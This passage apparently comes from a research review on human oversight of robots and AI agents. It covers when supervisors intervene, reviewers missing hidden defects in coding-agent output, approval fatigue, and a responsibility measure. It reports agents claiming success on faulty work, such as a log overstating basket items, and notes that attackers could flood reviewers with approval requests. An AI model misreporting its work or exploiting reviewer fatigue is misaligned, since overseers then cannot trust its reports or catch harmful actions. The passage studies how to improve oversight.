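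The supervisors took over when the robot had made no progress for a while or was losing ground, not in response to particularly bad single moves. The robot's moves at the time of a takeover were about as good as its moves at other times, according to the reference policy's estimates. The supervisors' corrections were worse than both the reference policy's actions and the actions of people who demonstrated the whole task, and they did not consistently improve the robot's situation.

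These corrections were suboptimal, but they may still have been better than what the robot was about to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the corrections with the actions the robot preferred once it had finished learning, and the robot's actions scored at least as well. But both ways of working succeeded about 70–80% of the time, and the researchers think much of the gap comes from different but workable solutions, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A stronger test would compare each correction with what the robot would have done at that moment and include more than eight people.

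In another robot study, reported in *MILE* (2025), participants could take control whenever they liked and had no instructions on how often to do so. Their intervention rate was about 30–40%. Without an estimate of how the robot would have done alone, we can't tell whether this rate was too high, too low or about right.

### Mistakes without warning signs

A supervisor can see that something is wrong when a robot gets stuck, but an AI agent can make a mistake and report success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

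Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). They seldom realized they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced Python programmers found more defects than beginners did, but people with more experience of AI agents did not find more than those with less.

The participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. When they resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Keystrokes are therefore a poor measure of oversight, and an employer who used them could mistake a careful reviewer for an idle one.

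A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after one with failed checks, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These are small numbers, and the second figure comes from only six people.

Reviewers in the study applied too little scrutiny when a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, but this result doesn't establish how much scrutiny is right under other conditions. If only one task in 100 had such a defect, and five extra minutes were always enough to find it, reviewers would spend more than eight hours on extra checks for each defect they found. That would be worthwhile for payment software but probably not for a script used only once.

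Reviewers also miss errors by computer-use agents, which operate a web browser and other programs for a person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company used such an agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza or comparing ticket prices. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping basket and believed it, though the basket held only two.

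The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

Planning may help more than better monitoring. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not equally improve how well participants corrected such actions once they were visible. Interventions also depended on participants recognising that a risky moment needed their judgment.

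Together with the robot studies, these results suggest that people react mostly to visible trouble. If so, the same reviewer could intervene too often in some runs and too seldom in others. The reviewer may take over from an agent that pauses or goes back over its work, even though it would have recovered, and not intervene when an agent proceeds smoothly in the wrong direction. None of these studies tested both parts of this prediction, which would require both runs that look bad but end well and runs that look good but end badly.

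### Too little knowledge, too many requests

Some researchers think the main danger is that people will become unable to intervene at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow. It also asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). Over time, users lose the skills they need to notice a mistake, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills in practice.

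The argument extends an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of generative AI and developers' own accounts. They do not report a new experiment, and it remains uncertain how fast people who supervise agents lose their skills. They recommend interfaces that slow the user down at important moments, rotation of overseers and regular practice of the underlying work.

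Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory supports part of this. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, the researchers found that oversight requires users to understand the system adequately, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control and intervene before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. In the full primer, Data & Society (2026), a research institute, recommends assigning oversight only when people have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully.

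*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that if a reviewer lacks the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change the action or the time to step in, the organisation should move the responsibility to whoever already has these controls. Otherwise it will blame the person nearest to the failure without giving anybody a way to prevent the next one.

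This work concerns the difficulty of oversight and provides no evidence on whether people who can intervene do so too often. But unnecessary checks can contribute to both problems, because each one uses up attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate and finds that asking for approval too often can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

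An ordinary reviewer can catch more harmful actions when asked to approve fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them harmful, and the reviewer has time to examine 40 properly and recognises 90% of the harmful actions they examine. If the reviewer has to approve all 200 and examines 40 at random, they will catch 0.7 harmful actions a day on average. If the agent asks for approval of only the 40 riskiest actions, and these include three of the four harmful ones, the reviewer will catch 2.7 on average. The drawback is that the fourth harmful action goes ahead without any review.

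*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a person cannot approve every action in a long task. It instead describes a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, but this person learns of harm to individuals late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions beforehand. The system would hold only the action awaiting confirmation and the steps that depend on it, so the agent could continue with the rest of the task while waiting.

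Some evidence suggests that people like being asked to confirm only an agent's irreversible steps. The blogger Changkun describes a study in which this approach shortened tasks by 13.5%, and four in five participants preferred it to confirming everything or only the final result. These figures don't include the number of mistakes caught, so they don't show whether the approach also made the tasks safer.

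### Entropy over a sequence of approvals

The ResQu measure could in principle be extended to an agent that asks a person to approve each step. Let Yₜ be everything the agent did and showed at step t, including its own estimate of the risk, and Xₜ the person's decision to approve or reject. One possible formula adds up the uncertainty over all the steps:

Resp = Σ H(Xₜ | X₁ … Xₜ₋₁, Y₁ … Yₜ) / Σ H(Xₜ | X₁ … Xₜ₋₁).

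The numerator is an observer's uncertainty about each decision, given the person's earlier decisions and everything the agent has done so far. The denominator is the observer's uncertainty given only the earlier decisions. As in the original measure, the result ranges from 0 to 1.

The observer must not know what the agent did after the person's decision. Suppose the agent asks to delete some files and, if the person refuses, asks to archive them instead. Anyone who sees the second request knows that the person refused the first. If the observer had the complete log, no uncertainty about the refusal would remain, and the measure would assign the person no responsibility for a decision that changed the rest of the task.

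The analyst must also choose which outcome to measure. The formula uses the approvals, but Douer and Meyer's original definition uses the resulting action. Suppose the agent is equally likely to request any of eight actions, and the person rejects 5% of requests regardless of the action. The person's responsibility for the approvals is 100%, because knowing the request does not help to predict the decision. Their responsibility for the actions carried out is 9%, because most of the uncertainty is about what the agent will request. Even if the agent and the person behave the same way, this figure falls to 5% when the analyst distinguishes 64 kinds of action instead of eight.

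The score would also not depend on how much each step matters, just as it doesn't for single decisions. Suppose a reviewer makes ten decisions, nine of them about formatting. The reviewer decides these by taste and is equally likely to approve or reject each one. The tenth is about whether to delete a database, and here the reviewer always follows the agent's risk assessment, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The reviewer's responsibility over the ten decisions is 90%, but it is zero for the only important one.

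An early refusal that prevents 20 further actions would count as a single decision. A choice between "approve" and "reject" also cannot represent a reviewer rewriting the agent's plan or taking over. The calculation would need a lot of data too. Even if each step consisted only of a red or green light from the agent and a choice to approve or reject, ten steps could unfold in more than a million ways, so the analyst would have to assume that only the last few steps affect each decision.

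To find out whether an intervention helped, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. The researchers who simulated sepsis treatment had to use a model to estimate this. A researcher can often restore a software agent to the moment before the intervention and let it continue alone. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with their robot. They continued the simulation from each participant's intervention and compared the area the robot then explored with the area it would have explored without help.

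A researcher could repeat such runs many times for an AI agent, with and without the person's intervention, to estimate how much each check, stop or correction was worth. The researcher could then compare that estimate with the time the reviewer spent. The method only works for tasks that a computer can reproduce, such as programming in a closed test environment. It would not work for Taobao's customer service chats, because an upset customer cannot go through the same chat again without the supervisor.
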